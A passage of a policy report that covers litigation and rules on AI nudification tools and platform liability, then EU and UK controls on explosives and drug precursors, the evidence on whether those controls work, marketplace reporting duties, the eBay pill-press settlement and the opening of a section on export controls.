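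The trial judge, Donovan Frank, did not decide these questions. On July 31 he refused to block the law temporarily, and on September 4 he refused an injunction for the rest of the lawsuit. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as writing that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional argument, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, AI Challenge Watch's page tracking the case.

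By then, the US Justice Department had entered the case with a filing on August 18. Constantin reports that the department took no position on the injunction, but argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

xAI appealed, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted the company an injunction while the appeal continues. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes this as putting the law on hold. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it reveals little about which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges. In November the First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff, in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026), wrote that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company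 must have before a state can hold it liable.

The pause may not protect other platforms to the same extent as xAI, because xAI's original motion asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI. It also may not stop victims from bringing their own lawsuits, because the attorney general is the only defendant.

### The UK offence

In February 2025 the UK government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed to make it an offence to create, possess or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to link a tool to any particular image, which they can rarely do.

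The proposed offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. It would cover an adapter trained to produce abuse images, but a general image model that could be misused to produce them would be much harder to bring within it. General models still need testing, and a tester who gets one to produce an illegal image may commit a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests. A hosting platform would not receive that protection simply because it wanted to check its users' uploads.

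### One complaint under three legal systems

Suppose a woman tells a hosting platform that one of its adapters depicts her, and sends a link to the adapter's page. She is an adult, and the page shows realistic sexual images of her that she did not consent to.

In the EU, her message starts the notice procedure. The platform can see the images, and her statement is good evidence that she did not consent. If national law prohibits the images, the platform must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. A 2024 EU directive requires member countries to make it a crime to publish such images when this is likely to cause serious harm, but gives them until June 2027. For the adapter itself, she would need to identify a law that makes the file illegal. If establishing that it is illegal requires detailed legal analysis, her notice may not count as giving the platform knowledge of illegal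 content.

In the US, the Take It Down Act would require a covered platform to remove the sample images within 48 hours of a valid request. It would not require the platform to remove the adapter, and Section 230 would give the platform a strong defence if she sued over that file. She would have a better case if the platform had used the adapter to generate images on its own computers. Minnesota's law would not require her to send a notice, but she would have to show that someone had used the adapter to nudify a picture of her. The platform could argue that doing so took technical skill.

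In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms where users share content to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Sharing a realistic sexual deepfake without consent is already a crime, so the platform should remove the sample images. The proposed offence for child abuse tools would not help her, because she is an adult. The government said in December 2025 that it would also ban nudification tools, which could make the adapter itself illegal.

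If she were 17, the platform's legal position would be very different in all three systems. The images could be child sexual abuse material, and Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal prosecution over such material. In the UK, the adapter itself could be a prohibited tool under the proposed offence, even if the uploader had deleted every picture from the page.

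## What must online marketplaces do about explosives precursors?

In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires online marketplaces to look for suspicious transactions involving explosives precursors without waiting for a complaint. These chemicals have ordinary uses, for example in cleaning products or farming, but people can also use them to make bombs. The rules took effect on February 1, 2021, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019).

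The regulation has two lists of chemicals. Private individuals may not buy, own or use chemicals on the first list above a set strength, unless their country issues licences and they hold one. The law calls these products "restricted". Anyone may buy the chemicals on the second list. Sellers and marketplaces must report suspicious deals involving chemicals on either list, at almost any strength. The rules also apply to someone who gives a chemical away.

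### How sellers and marketplaces divide the work

Sellers are responsible for verifying customers. Each time a private individual buys a restricted product, the seller must check the buyer's identity and licence and write the amount bought on the licence. When a business buys one, the seller must ask for the company's details, the intended use and proof of identity from the person placing the order, then judge whether that use fits the company's trade. Sellers must keep these records for 18 months and show them to inspectors or police on request.

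A seller who checked a business within the past year does not need to check it again unless the new order is significantly different. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) give the examples of a new delivery address or a much larger quantity with no logical explanation. They also warn that company details can mislead, since a student may know a university's address and tax number and talk like an expert, but probably has no authority to order chemicals on its behalf.

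The regulation defines a marketplace as an intermediary service through which sellers and buyers conclude a sale. The sale can take place on the seller's own website if that site uses the marketplace's computing services. A site that only carries advertisements for sales arranged elsewhere appears to fall outside the definition.

Article 7 requires a marketplace to make sure that its sellers know their obligations, and Article 8 requires it to take measures to help them comply. The Commission suggests telling sellers about the rules when they register or create a listing, and giving them a tool to check whether a licence is authentic. The marketplace does not have to check a buyer's identity or licence, or approve a seller in advance. By contrast, *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that draft rules on drug precursors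 would make marketplaces verify sellers' authorisations before listings go live.

Article 9 gives marketplaces the same reporting duty as sellers. Both must have "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate procedures" to detect suspicious transactions. A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally. Warning signs include a buyer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, orders an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification or insists on an odd payment method. One such sign may be enough to justify a report, but it does not automatically require one.

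The regulation lets each company adapt its procedures to the setting in which it sells, because a marketplace has only orders, addresses and payments to go on and can't notice that a customer is nervous, as a shop assistant can. For online sales, the Commission suggests software that searches for the names of listed chemicals and for repeated small orders by one customer. It also suggests reviewing past sales every week or month and having trained staff check what the software flags. Whether a company's procedures are proportionate depends partly on its size and resources.

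The company must report within 24 hours of concluding that a deal is suspicious. A marketplace that reviews its sales once a month could therefore report a deal weeks after the order and still meet the deadline. By then the buyer would probably have the product. Such a slow review might not count as an appropriate procedure, but the regulation sets no minimum frequency for reviews.

Sellers and marketplaces must report suspicious purchases, including attempted ones, to a national contact point, which must be available day and night. They have to explain their suspicion and identify the customer if they can. They may refuse a suspicious sale but do not have to, partly because a refusal could put shop staff in danger. An employee who feels threatened can complete the sale and report it afterwards.

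### How the drafters handled the ban on general monitoring

The European Commission proposed the regulation in April 2018. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) counted marketplaces as "economic operators", the law's term for businesses that supply the chemicals. But the proposal exempted marketplaces that act as intermediaries from the duty to have detection procedures.

The European Commission's *Online marketplaces* (2019) explains that the exemption was made because of the e-Commerce Directive, an EU law from 2000. Articles 14 and 15 of that directive were earlier versions of the Digital Services Act's liability protection for hosts and its ban on general monitoring. The Commission worried that a duty to detect suspicious sales would conflict with both articles.

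The European Parliament deleted the exemption and did not replace it. The Council, which represents the member countries' governments, also deleted it but added safeguards. These included a requirement that procedures be "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" and targeted to the setting of the sale, and a rule that a marketplace would not be liable for a transaction it had missed despite its due diligence. In January 2019 the Commission accepted the Council's approach and suggested changes to the recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law.

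The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) kept most of the safeguards. Article 9 contains the Council's wording almost unchanged. Recital 15 explains that marketplaces are "mere intermediaries" and therefore not economic operators, so they don't have to verify customers. Recital 16 says that the duties should not amount to a general monitoring obligation. The Commission had also wanted recital 16 to state that Articles 14 and 15 of the e-Commerce Directive were unaffected, but the final version does not mention the directive.

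In January 2019 the Commission described the protection from liability as part of the binding articles, but in the final law it appears only in recital 16. This makes it weaker, because courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital can't create an exemption on its own. The difference may be small in practice, because Article 9 requires only proportionate procedures, and the 24-hour deadline applies only once a marketplace considers a transaction suspicious. A marketplace with good procedures that missed a sale would have a strong defence even without the recital.

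These duties are "specific" because the marketplace's software looks for a short list of named substances, and staff then examine only the sales that involve them. The software may have to search every listing to find those substances, but nobody has to decide whether everything else on the site is legal. This distinction is reasonable, although the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

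### One order from a third-party seller

Suppose a man in Sweden wants a restricted product for a hobby and finds an independent company selling it on a large marketplace.

The marketplace should already have told the seller about the rules, and the seller's supplier must have told the seller that the product is restricted. When the order arrives, the seller has to check whether the buyer's country allows the sale. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), Sweden has a licensing system for four substances, while Belgium and France prohibit sales to private individuals. If the man lived in Belgium, the seller would have to refuse his order, however good his reasons were.

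In Sweden, the seller must check the buyer's licence. The guidelines recommend asking for scans of the licence and an identity document before completing the sale. The seller compares the names on the two documents and checks that the licence covers this substance, strength and quantity. At the door, the delivery driver checks the buyer's photo identification again, hands the package only to the buyer and can record the amount on the licence. The seller is still responsible for the check if the driver makes a mistake.

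The seller then keeps the buyer's name, the numbers of both documents and a note of how it verified them. The marketplace doesn't need copies, even if it provided the page where the buyer uploaded his licence, because under the regulation it is only helping the seller do the check.

Unlike the seller, though, the marketplace can compare orders across its whole site. If the man had bought modest amounts from several companies in the same week, each company might have seen one ordinary order, but the marketplace could have seen the total. It would have had to report the pattern if it concluded that the pattern was suspicious. A seller who became suspicious first would also have had to report the order to the authorities, and pressing a "report" button on the marketplace's site would not have been enough.

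If the man had no licence, the seller could not supply him. The missing licence alone would not make the order suspicious, since many hobbyists may not know they need one. If he then claimed to be buying for a company but would not name it, the seller would have much better grounds to report the order.

### Why the EU replaced its 2013 rules

The EU began restricting sales of explosives precursors to the public in 2014, under a regulation adopted in 2013. The Commission reported in a 2018 memorandum that fewer of these products were on sale to consumers and that member countries had received more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. The increase in reports alone does not show that the rules worked, because it may mean that sellers had become better at noticing suspicious customers or that more people were trying to make bombs.

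The Commission concluded that the 2013 regulation had not stopped people from making explosives at home. It listed attacks in Madrid (2004), London (2005), Paris, Brussels, Manchester and Parsons Green, a London Underground station. The last four are more relevant as evidence because they took place while the regulation was in force. The first two happened long before it, and the Madrid bombers used stolen mining explosives, not homemade ones.

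Two of those four involved online shopping. At the Parsons Green bomber's trial, the court heard that he had bought one of his chemicals on Amazon. The Manchester bomber and his brother got some of theirs through Amazon orders that other people placed for them. Identity checks might not have exposed the Manchester purchases, because the buyers used their own names.

The old regulation also let countries choose between a ban, a licence and a register in which sellers only recorded who had bought what. The Commission found that registers did not deter criminals, and people reportedly bought chemicals in countries with weaker rules or online, where sellers did not always apply the rules. Companies could buy chemicals they had no professional need for. Bomb-makers also developed new methods, partly to get round the controls.

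Enforcement was also uneven. Some sellers did not know about the rules, and some countries did not inspect systematically. According to a European Parliament summary of an earlier Commission report, authorities also struggled to reach the many businesses involved and to police internet sales and imports.

In a public consultation that closed in February 2018, most respondents thought the system cost relatively little but only partly protected the public. Only 83 replies came in, mainly from businesses that make, sell or use the chemicals and from their trade associations. Their view on costs is still informative because they had a reason to complain about expensive rules, but they were less well placed to judge how much safer the public had become.

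The 2019 regulation abolished the registers, set common conditions for licences and made clear that online sellers have the same duties as shops. The Commission expected its proposal to cost businesses €24 million to €83 million a year and public authorities €8 million to €18 million a year, after some initial spending. It expected clearer rules to save businesses €25 million to €75 million a year. It also estimated that reducing crime, including terrorism, could bring benefits worth up to €500 million.

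These figures are a poor guide to what the marketplace duties cost. They are forecasts from before the law existed, and they were based on the Commission's version of it, which exempted marketplaces from running detection procedures. The largest figure is also an upper limit that depends on how many attacks the rules would prevent.

### Have the 2019 rules worked?

There is no causal estimate of how many attacks the 2019 regulation has prevented, or of how much the marketplace duties contributed. The Commission adopted a monitoring programme in June 2020 to collect data on the regulation's results. But its November 2025 overview of the law gives no figures for inspections, test purchases or suspicious transaction reports, so readers cannot tell from it how often marketplaces make such reports.

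Article 21 required the Commission to evaluate the regulation and report its main findings by February 2, 2026. The Commission held a public consultation from March to June 2025 on the law's effectiveness, its costs and its effect on fundamental rights. In November 2025 it said the evaluation was still under way.

The Commission began preparing a revision before the evaluation was complete. In July 2024 it announced plans to fix shortcomings and possibly cover more high-risk chemicals, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks the proposal. The European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* lists the threat from "alternative explosives precursors" as a subject of the 2025 consultation. This suggests that officials were worried about bomb-makers switching to unlisted chemicals, but it doesn't show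 that they had measured how often this happens.

Even with good data, the effect of the rules would be hard to estimate. Bomb attacks are rare, so a change of one or two a year could be due to chance. The rules took effect across the EU on the same day, so there is no similar group of countries without them to use as a comparison. A researcher could compare countries that ban sales with countries that license them, but those countries may face different threats, and a buyer can order from abroad. Police also have good reasons not to disclose reports that led to an investigation.

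Individual cases show that reporting suspicious orders can work. In February 2011 a US chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. An intermediary, the freight company due to deliver the order, also contacted the authorities. Investigators found that Aldawsari had been planning a bombing, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. The case does not show how often such reports are useful or how many dangerous orders nobody notices.

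In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a study of whether the country should restrict access to explosives precursors. Its committee traced the chemicals through their supply chains and recommended concentrating on retail sales, including online ones, where it saw gaps in oversight. It compared options such as restricting sales to the public, issuing licences and training businesses to spot suspicious customers. The comparison was qualitative, and the committee asked the Department of Homeland Security to analyse specific measures more rigorously. The study contains no estimate of how many attacks such controls prevent.

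### The UK's separate rules

The UK left the EU before the 2019 regulation took effect, and Great Britain kept its own controls under the Poisons Act 1972. After a bomb exploded outside a Liverpool hospital in November 2021, the government consulted on stronger controls, including new obligations for online marketplaces and better checks on professional buyers. Changes that took effect in October 2023 extended the duty to report suspicious transactions to marketplaces.

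The government had limited information from retailers when it designed these changes. The British Retail Consortium, a trade association, said in its response, *Amendment to the Poisons Act 1972*, that it had no data on how much of these chemicals its members sold or how customers used them, so it did not answer any of the specific questions. Without figures from before the change, it will be harder to tell whether the new duties have reduced risky sales or only added paperwork.

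*Consultation on control of explosive precursors*, a notice to local businesses, explains that Northern Ireland has continued to apply the EU regulation since February 2021 under the trade arrangements that followed Brexit. The Northern Ireland Office's *Explosives Precursors Consultation Document* (2025) proposed strengthening the rules there with measures similar to Great Britain's. The UK therefore has two systems, but researchers could learn little about which works better by comparing the number of attacks, because Northern Ireland has a much longer history of bombings.

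## What did controls on drug precursors prevent?

Controls on drug precursors have caused shortages, but mostly temporary ones. After the US government closed two large suppliers in 1995, methamphetamine became more expensive and weaker, and hospital admissions fell by half, but the price returned to normal within four months. Later limits on pharmacy sales led to fewer home laboratories, but drug use did not change much. In the EU, producers have avoided the controls by switching to chemicals not yet listed.

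Researchers know more about these controls than about controls on explosives precursors, because drug use is common enough to show up in prices, hospital records and police data.

### How the system works

Drug precursors are chemicals that people can use to make illegal drugs. Many also go into medicines, perfumes, plastics or fertilisers. Article 12 of the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking requires governments to take the measures they consider appropriate to prevent diversion, the passage of these chemicals from lawful trade into drug production.

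The convention lists the chemicals in two tables. For those in the stricter table, a country can ask exporting countries for a pre-export notice, which warns it before a shipment leaves. Officials can then check that the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the chemical. Under Article 12, companies should also tell the authorities about suspicious orders, and governments should report their seizures every year to the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties.

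The EU applies the convention through two regulations, one for trade inside the EU and one for trade with other countries. They list individual chemicals, known as "scheduled" substances, and set strict conditions for trade in them (Bąkowski, 2026, *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*). Companies that trade in the most sensitive ones need a licence, must secure their premises and may sell only to customers who also have the right paperwork. Sellers must report suspicious transactions and keep their records for three years.

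About 4,000 companies held a licence or registration in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). Lawful use of drug precursors in the EU totals 10.6 million tonnes a year, while the seizures, thefts and stopped shipments that countries reported in 2023 involved about 541 tonnes. The known illegal trade is therefore equal to around 0.005% of lawful use, which helps explain why sellers rarely notice it.

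Customers must also provide a signed and stamped declaration, on headed notepaper, of what they will use the chemical for. Checking these declarations costs companies about €22.5 million a year, more than two thirds of what they spend on the main duties under the regulations. In interviews for the impact assessment, companies described the declarations as error-prone and easy to falsify. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would abolish them because they create work "without clear benefits" for spotting suspicious deals. It would keep the duty to check that a customer has a licence, which the Commission considers an efficient test of reliability. This makes sense because an authority examines a company before granting a licence, whereas buyers write their own declarations.

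### The 1995 closure of two suppliers

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that together supplied more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the United States. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the consequences in *The War on Drugs* (2009), mainly with data from California.

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from about 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by about half, and admissions to drug treatment by about 35%. Among arrested people who were tested for drugs, methamphetamine use fell by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine offences halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property crime or violent crime.

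The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. The DEA had removed two suppliers, but demand remained, and anyone who could find another source could profit from the high price.

Dobkin and Nicosia compared the months before the closure with the months after it. The two companies supplied producers nationwide, so there was no unaffected region to use as a comparison, and something else that happened in mid-1995 could in principle explain the results. That is unlikely, because the change was sudden and several independent measures moved together. Less active policing, for example, could have reduced arrests, but it would not have reduced hospital admissions or made the drug weaker.

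This is the strongest evidence that precursor controls can reduce drug use. Even a temporary fall of this size is a considerable benefit from action against two companies. But the fall depended on an unusual market in which a few companies provided much of the supply. Closing two small suppliers among hundreds would probably have had no measurable effect.

### Limits on pharmacy sales

Small-scale producers could get a precursor from ordinary cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, many US states restricted sales of these medicines, for example by moving them behind the pharmacy counter or limiting how much one customer could buy. In 2006, a federal law required customers to show photo identification and pharmacies to record their purchases.

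In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg evaluated the state laws. Because the states acted at different times, the economists could compare changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. The 1995 study had no such comparison group. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by about 36%. Most of the reduction was in small laboratories, and methamphetamine use changed little.

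The two studies probably reached different results because the controls affected different producers. The 1995 closure hit companies that sold in bulk and supplied much of the market, while the pharmacy laws mainly hit people who made small amounts for themselves and a few others. Larger producers, many of them in Mexico, did not depend on American pharmacies and could supply users who had lost a local source. Some home producers also got around the limits by having friends buy the medicine for them.

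The difference in methods may also have contributed. Drugs cross state borders easily, and if fewer laboratories in one state made the drug slightly scarcer everywhere, a comparison between states would miss that effect. The laboratory count includes only laboratories that the police found, so the true reduction may have been larger than 36% if officers in states with new laws looked harder, or smaller if they looked less.

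The pharmacy laws were still useful, even if just as many people used the drug, because they reduced the number of home laboratories, which cause fires, leave toxic waste and endanger children who live there. But someone who judged the laws only by the number of laboratories would have greatly overestimated their effect on drug use.

Lawful buyers also continue to lose time and money to precursor controls after the shortage has ended. The European Commission cites Benjamin Blemings and Scott Cunningham's *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor controls* (2025) on this point in weighing stricter rules.

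### How producers got round the EU's list

European producers of amphetamine and ecstasy have increasingly turned to designer precursors. These are close chemical relatives of listed precursors, devised by criminals to get around the list, much as someone might slightly alter a banned AI model and upload it again. They have no known lawful use outside research. They first appeared around 2010, and the European Commission thinks this happened because controls had made the traditional precursors harder to get. If so, the controls had an effect, since producers would have had little reason to develop substitutes if they could easily buy the originals.

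The EU's database shows how many tonnes of "key precursors", the chemicals that contain the core molecule of a drug, authorities have seized.

| Year | Designer precursors (tonnes) | Traditional precursors (tonnes) | Designer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 80% |
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 59% |
| 2014 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 45% |
| 2016 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 70% |
| 2017 | 35.6 | 13.9 | 72% |
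| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | 87% |
| 2019 | 38.9 | 14.0 | 74% |
| 2020 | 36.1 | 6.5 | 85% |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 2022 | 40.8 | 6.8 | 86% |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | 90% |

Designer precursors made up about 90% of the key precursors seized in 2023. Their share was already 80% in 2012, so the figures start too late to show the original switch away from traditional chemicals. Seizures of traditional precursors varied from year to year and were about three times as high in 2023 as in 2012, so the figures don't show a lasting fall in those seizures either.

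Individual listings had clearer effects. In late 2013 the EU listed a designer precursor for amphetamine, and seizures of it dropped significantly. By 2018 producers had switched to a second substance, and then, expecting the EU to list it, to a third. The EU listed both in 2020. Seizures of those two also declined, but by then, according to the Commission, criminals were already preparing the next substitutes. The EU listed more designer precursors in 2022 and 2023, and total seizures of such substances reached their highest level in 2023.

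Listing a substance can easily take a year. The Commission has to consult the public and the EU's trading partners, and the European Parliament and the governments then have two months to object. Producers need less time to devise a replacement. A recent listing took nearly as long. The EU's drugs agency assessed nine precursors in 2025 (EUDA, 2026), the Commission published the law listing them in April 2026, and the controls applied from September 18.

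### What seizure figures can and can't show

Seizure totals depend on the work of police and customs as well as the size of the illegal trade. If a country doubles its port inspections, it may seize twice as much while traffickers ship the same amount. A single very large seizure can also skew the total for a year.

Seizures of designer precursors fell by 78% in the year after the 2013 listing, but seizures of traditional precursors, which the new listing did not cover, fell by 91%. Something other than the listing must explain at least part of the decline, or 2013 may have been an exceptional year.

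A fall in seizures of one substance soon after its listing is better evidence. Listing gives officials more power to seize a chemical, so seizures would probably rise if the trade did not change. The most likely explanation for a fall is that traffickers stopped using the substance, although some may have become better at hiding it. Either way, a fall in seizures of one chemical does not mean that producers made fewer drugs.

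Other estimates suggest that most of the supply gets through. Authorities seized about 48 tonnes of key precursors for amphetamines and ecstasy in 2022. Producers would have needed between 197.5 and 378.5 tonnes, depending on their methods, to make the amount of these drugs that people in the EU consumed that year. They probably needed more, because they also made drugs for export. One Dutch study estimated that producers in the Netherlands alone made 614 tonnes of amphetamine-type drugs in 2017, including about five times as much amphetamine as the whole EU consumed. All these numbers are uncertain, but together they make it hard to argue that controls have kept precursors scarce.

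The Commission nevertheless estimated that stricter rules could reduce the availability of precursors for illegal drug production by about 60%. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such estimates internally, asked for a detailed justification. An annex to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) says officials responded by explaining their method further and highlighting its limitations. The proposal says that previous interventions reduced availability by about 60%. Producers quickly found substitutes after earlier listings, so it would be safer to treat the figure as a possible short-term effect.

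### Why did companies report so little?

In 2023, sixteen EU countries received a total of 324 suspicious transaction reports. Three of them received about two thirds of the reports, and seven other countries received none. That year, authorities made about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors that had come from lawful trade, or roughly six for every report.

This comparison is only a rough guide to the number of suspicious sales that companies missed. Police may make several seizures from one diverted delivery, and a good report may stop a sale, leaving nothing to seize. The European Commission does not say how many of the 324 reports were correct or led to an investigation. Still, the large differences between countries suggest that many companies do not report what they could, since a chemical seller in one country is unlikely to have no suspicious customers while sellers elsewhere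 have dozens.

The Commission gives several reasons. Some companies do not know the rules or the common ways of making drugs. National authorities also give only companies they trust their guidance on suspicious transactions and a list of unlisted chemicals to watch. This keeps the information away from criminals, but a company that sells an unlisted chemical may never learn that drug producers want it. In the Commission's surveys, 33 of 80 companies and 8 of 28 authorities were positive about their cooperation with each other.

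Better reporting would do little about designer precursors, because they rarely enter lawful supply chains. Traffickers order them from specialised producers, mislabel them and use false company names and addresses. Reputable chemical sellers will not see these shipments, even if they check every customer.

The EU already had a catch-all clause that allowed officials to act on suspicion against unlisted chemicals. The Commission's evaluation found that it had not worked. The clause allowed countries to give their authorities these powers but did not require it, and only a few did. Officials who had the powers often struggled to find enough evidence that an unlisted chemical was meant for drug production. At the EU's borders, officials could forbid an import or export but not seize the goods, so a trafficker could try again elsewhere.

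The Commission believes that criminals choose the easiest route into the EU, and seizures seem to support this. In 2023, 40% of the key precursors that authorities seized were found at the border of a country other than their intended destination, although some of these shipments may have passed through other countries for ordinary transport reasons.

### Banning whole families of chemicals

The proposal of December 2025 would replace both regulations and ban designer precursors as a separate category. Articles 5 and 37 would allow the Commission to list a group of related chemicals at once, for example by naming a base molecule and a limited number of changes to it. A producer who made one of those changes would then have a chemical that was already illegal. The Commission preferred a version covering roughly 110 to 200 designer precursors. It rejected a broader version covering 300 to 400,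 which would have cost authorities and companies more to enforce and was expected to achieve much the same results.

A wide ban could cover useful chemicals, so the proposal contains exceptions. Under Article 17, a researcher who needs a small quantity could notify the authorities five days in advance. Larger quantities, or other lawful uses, would require a licence under Article 18. If someone discovers a lawful use for a chemical in a banned group, the Commission could exempt that chemical. For traditional precursors, the Commission could list groups only where the UN convention required it.

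Companies told the Commission that they needed to know exactly which substances were illegal, ideally by registration number. A group listing makes this harder, because it can include chemicals that nobody has made or numbered yet. Under Article 25, the EU's drugs agency would run a public tool for checking whether a chemical belongs to a banned group. Authorities would have access to information about how criminals use each chemical, but this information would not have to be public, so the proposal only partly helps companies that don't know what to look for.

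Article 39 would let the Commission put an urgent listing into force immediately, though Parliament or the governments could object afterwards. Article 33 would require countries to tell each other without delay about large seizures of unlisted precursors. These changes would shorten how long a new substitute stays legal, which may matter as much as the group listings.

The new catch-all would be stronger at the border than inside the EU. Article 30 would allow customs officers to hold an unlisted chemical for up to 30 days on suspicion, and in some cases the trader would have to prove the chemical had a lawful purpose. For goods inside the EU, Article 29 would give authorities a similar power only over listed chemicals. The introduction to the proposal says they should be able to seize unlisted ones too, but the articles largely leave this to national law, as the present rules do.

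Some evidence suggests that banning a whole family of chemicals slows substitution. The United States banned fentanyl-related drugs as a class in 2018, and China did so in 2019. New variants then appeared much more slowly, according to US Justice Department testimony cited by the European Commission. But this evidence concerns finished drugs rather than precursors. Traffickers could also keep selling ordinary fentanyl, and US deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising for several years.

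### Duties for marketplaces

Article 8 of the Commission's proposal would give online marketplaces a fairly light duty. A marketplace would have to immediately report any information it learns about a suspicious transaction, or about a theft or large disappearance of a listed precursor. The proposal says this should not amount to a general monitoring obligation. Unlike the EU's explosives rules, it does not require marketplaces to have procedures for detecting suspicious sales, so a marketplace would have less to report if it never looked for them.

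There is little evidence about how much a stronger duty would achieve. Europol, the EU's police agency, says that criminals trade precursors on both ordinary websites and the dark web, but nobody in the EU monitors this systematically. Representatives of e-commerce platforms declined to be interviewed for the impact assessment. Buyers and sellers reportedly favour social media, but the proposal would probably not cover a social media site where they only make contact, because it defines a marketplace as a platform on which people can conclude a sale.

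Members of the European Parliament want to go further. Besides checking sellers' authorisations before their listings appear, marketplaces would have to demand corrections, suspend sellers who broke the rules or remove their listings, and report unauthorised sellers. They would face penalties if they didn't. The duty to report suspicious transactions would also cover unlisted precursors. The Brussels Times reported on November 4, 2026 that two parliamentary committees had approved this version by 85 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions.

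Checking an authorisation is a much clearer task than judging whether a customer seems suspicious. It would stop unlicensed sellers who trade openly, but not a seller who advertised a designer precursor under a false name. The committees also want to let individual countries temporarily restrict a dangerous new substance, after which the Commission would have three months to assess whether the whole EU should act.

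The EU has not yet adopted the law. A committee of Austria's upper house discussed the proposal in June with experts from the finance ministry, according to APA-OTS's *Neues Regelungs-Regime für Drogenausgangsstoffe in der EU geplant* (2026). The European Parliament's committees voted to open talks with the EU governments, but the governments must first agree their own position. Most of the rules would apply three years after the law enters into force, so the ban on designer precursors is unlikely to start before 2030.

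### The eBay settlement

The US government has already tried to hold a marketplace to the duties of a seller. In January 2024 eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle claims about pill presses, machines that compress powder into tablets. Small companies make vitamins with these presses, but drug dealers also use them to make counterfeit medicines, often containing fentanyl. The federal Controlled Substances Act covers pill presses as well as drug precursors. It requires sellers to verify buyers' identities, keep records and report the sales to the DEA.

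The Justice Department alleged that people had bought thousands of these presses through eBay and that the company had done none of this properly. Hundreds of the buyers had also used the site to buy moulds or stamps that would make their tablets look like real medicines. Buying both is a strong warning sign, and eBay was better placed to notice it than a seller who had supplied only the press.

eBay denied breaking the law. Besides paying, it agreed to maintain and improve its programme for controlling listings of pill presses and the parts used for counterfeiting. The payment was about 0.6% of its 2023 revenue of roughly $10 billion, so the threat of further cases may have mattered more to the company than the money.

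Because eBay settled, no court decided whether a marketplace counts as a seller under this law. The law applies to anyone who "distributes" a pill press, and eBay could have argued that only its sellers did. The company might also have relied on Section 230, which helped it defeat the government's environmental lawsuit later that year. No one has published an estimate of the settlement's effect on the supply of counterfeit pills. A buyer whom eBay turned away could still look for a press on another site or order one from abroad.

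## How do export controls treat brokers, carriers and distributors?

Export controls put the main duty on whoever sends a product abroad, but brokers, carriers and distributors can also break the law by helping with an illegal deal. The controls have made some weapons programmes slower and more expensive, but they have rarely cut off a determined buyer for long, usually because middlemen hid the real customer or the parts weren't on any control list. The US rules exempt technology that is freely available to the public, so they don't cover model weights that anyone can download.

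### Lists, uses and customers

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Dual-use controls cover items with both civilian and military uses. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Administration Regulations. The EU's version is Regulation 2021/821, which national authorities enforce.

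Both systems begin with a control list, which describes items by technical features such as a chip's processing power or a metal's strength. An exporter checks its product against the list and may need a licence if it matches, depending on the destination. A product just below a technical threshold is not on the list, so buyers can look for one that is nearly as good.

Exporters must also check who the customer is. The US Entity List names companies and other organisations that generally cannot receive American goods without a licence. A listed company can try to get around this by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the US extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS (2025) then suspended that rule for a year. It was scheduled to return on November 10, 2026.

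Catch-all controls cover items that are not on the control list. Under the US rules, an exporter needs a licence for almost any item it knows is for a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an exporter that is aware of such a use must tell its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. This duty applies in every EU country, unlike the optional catch-all for drug precursors.

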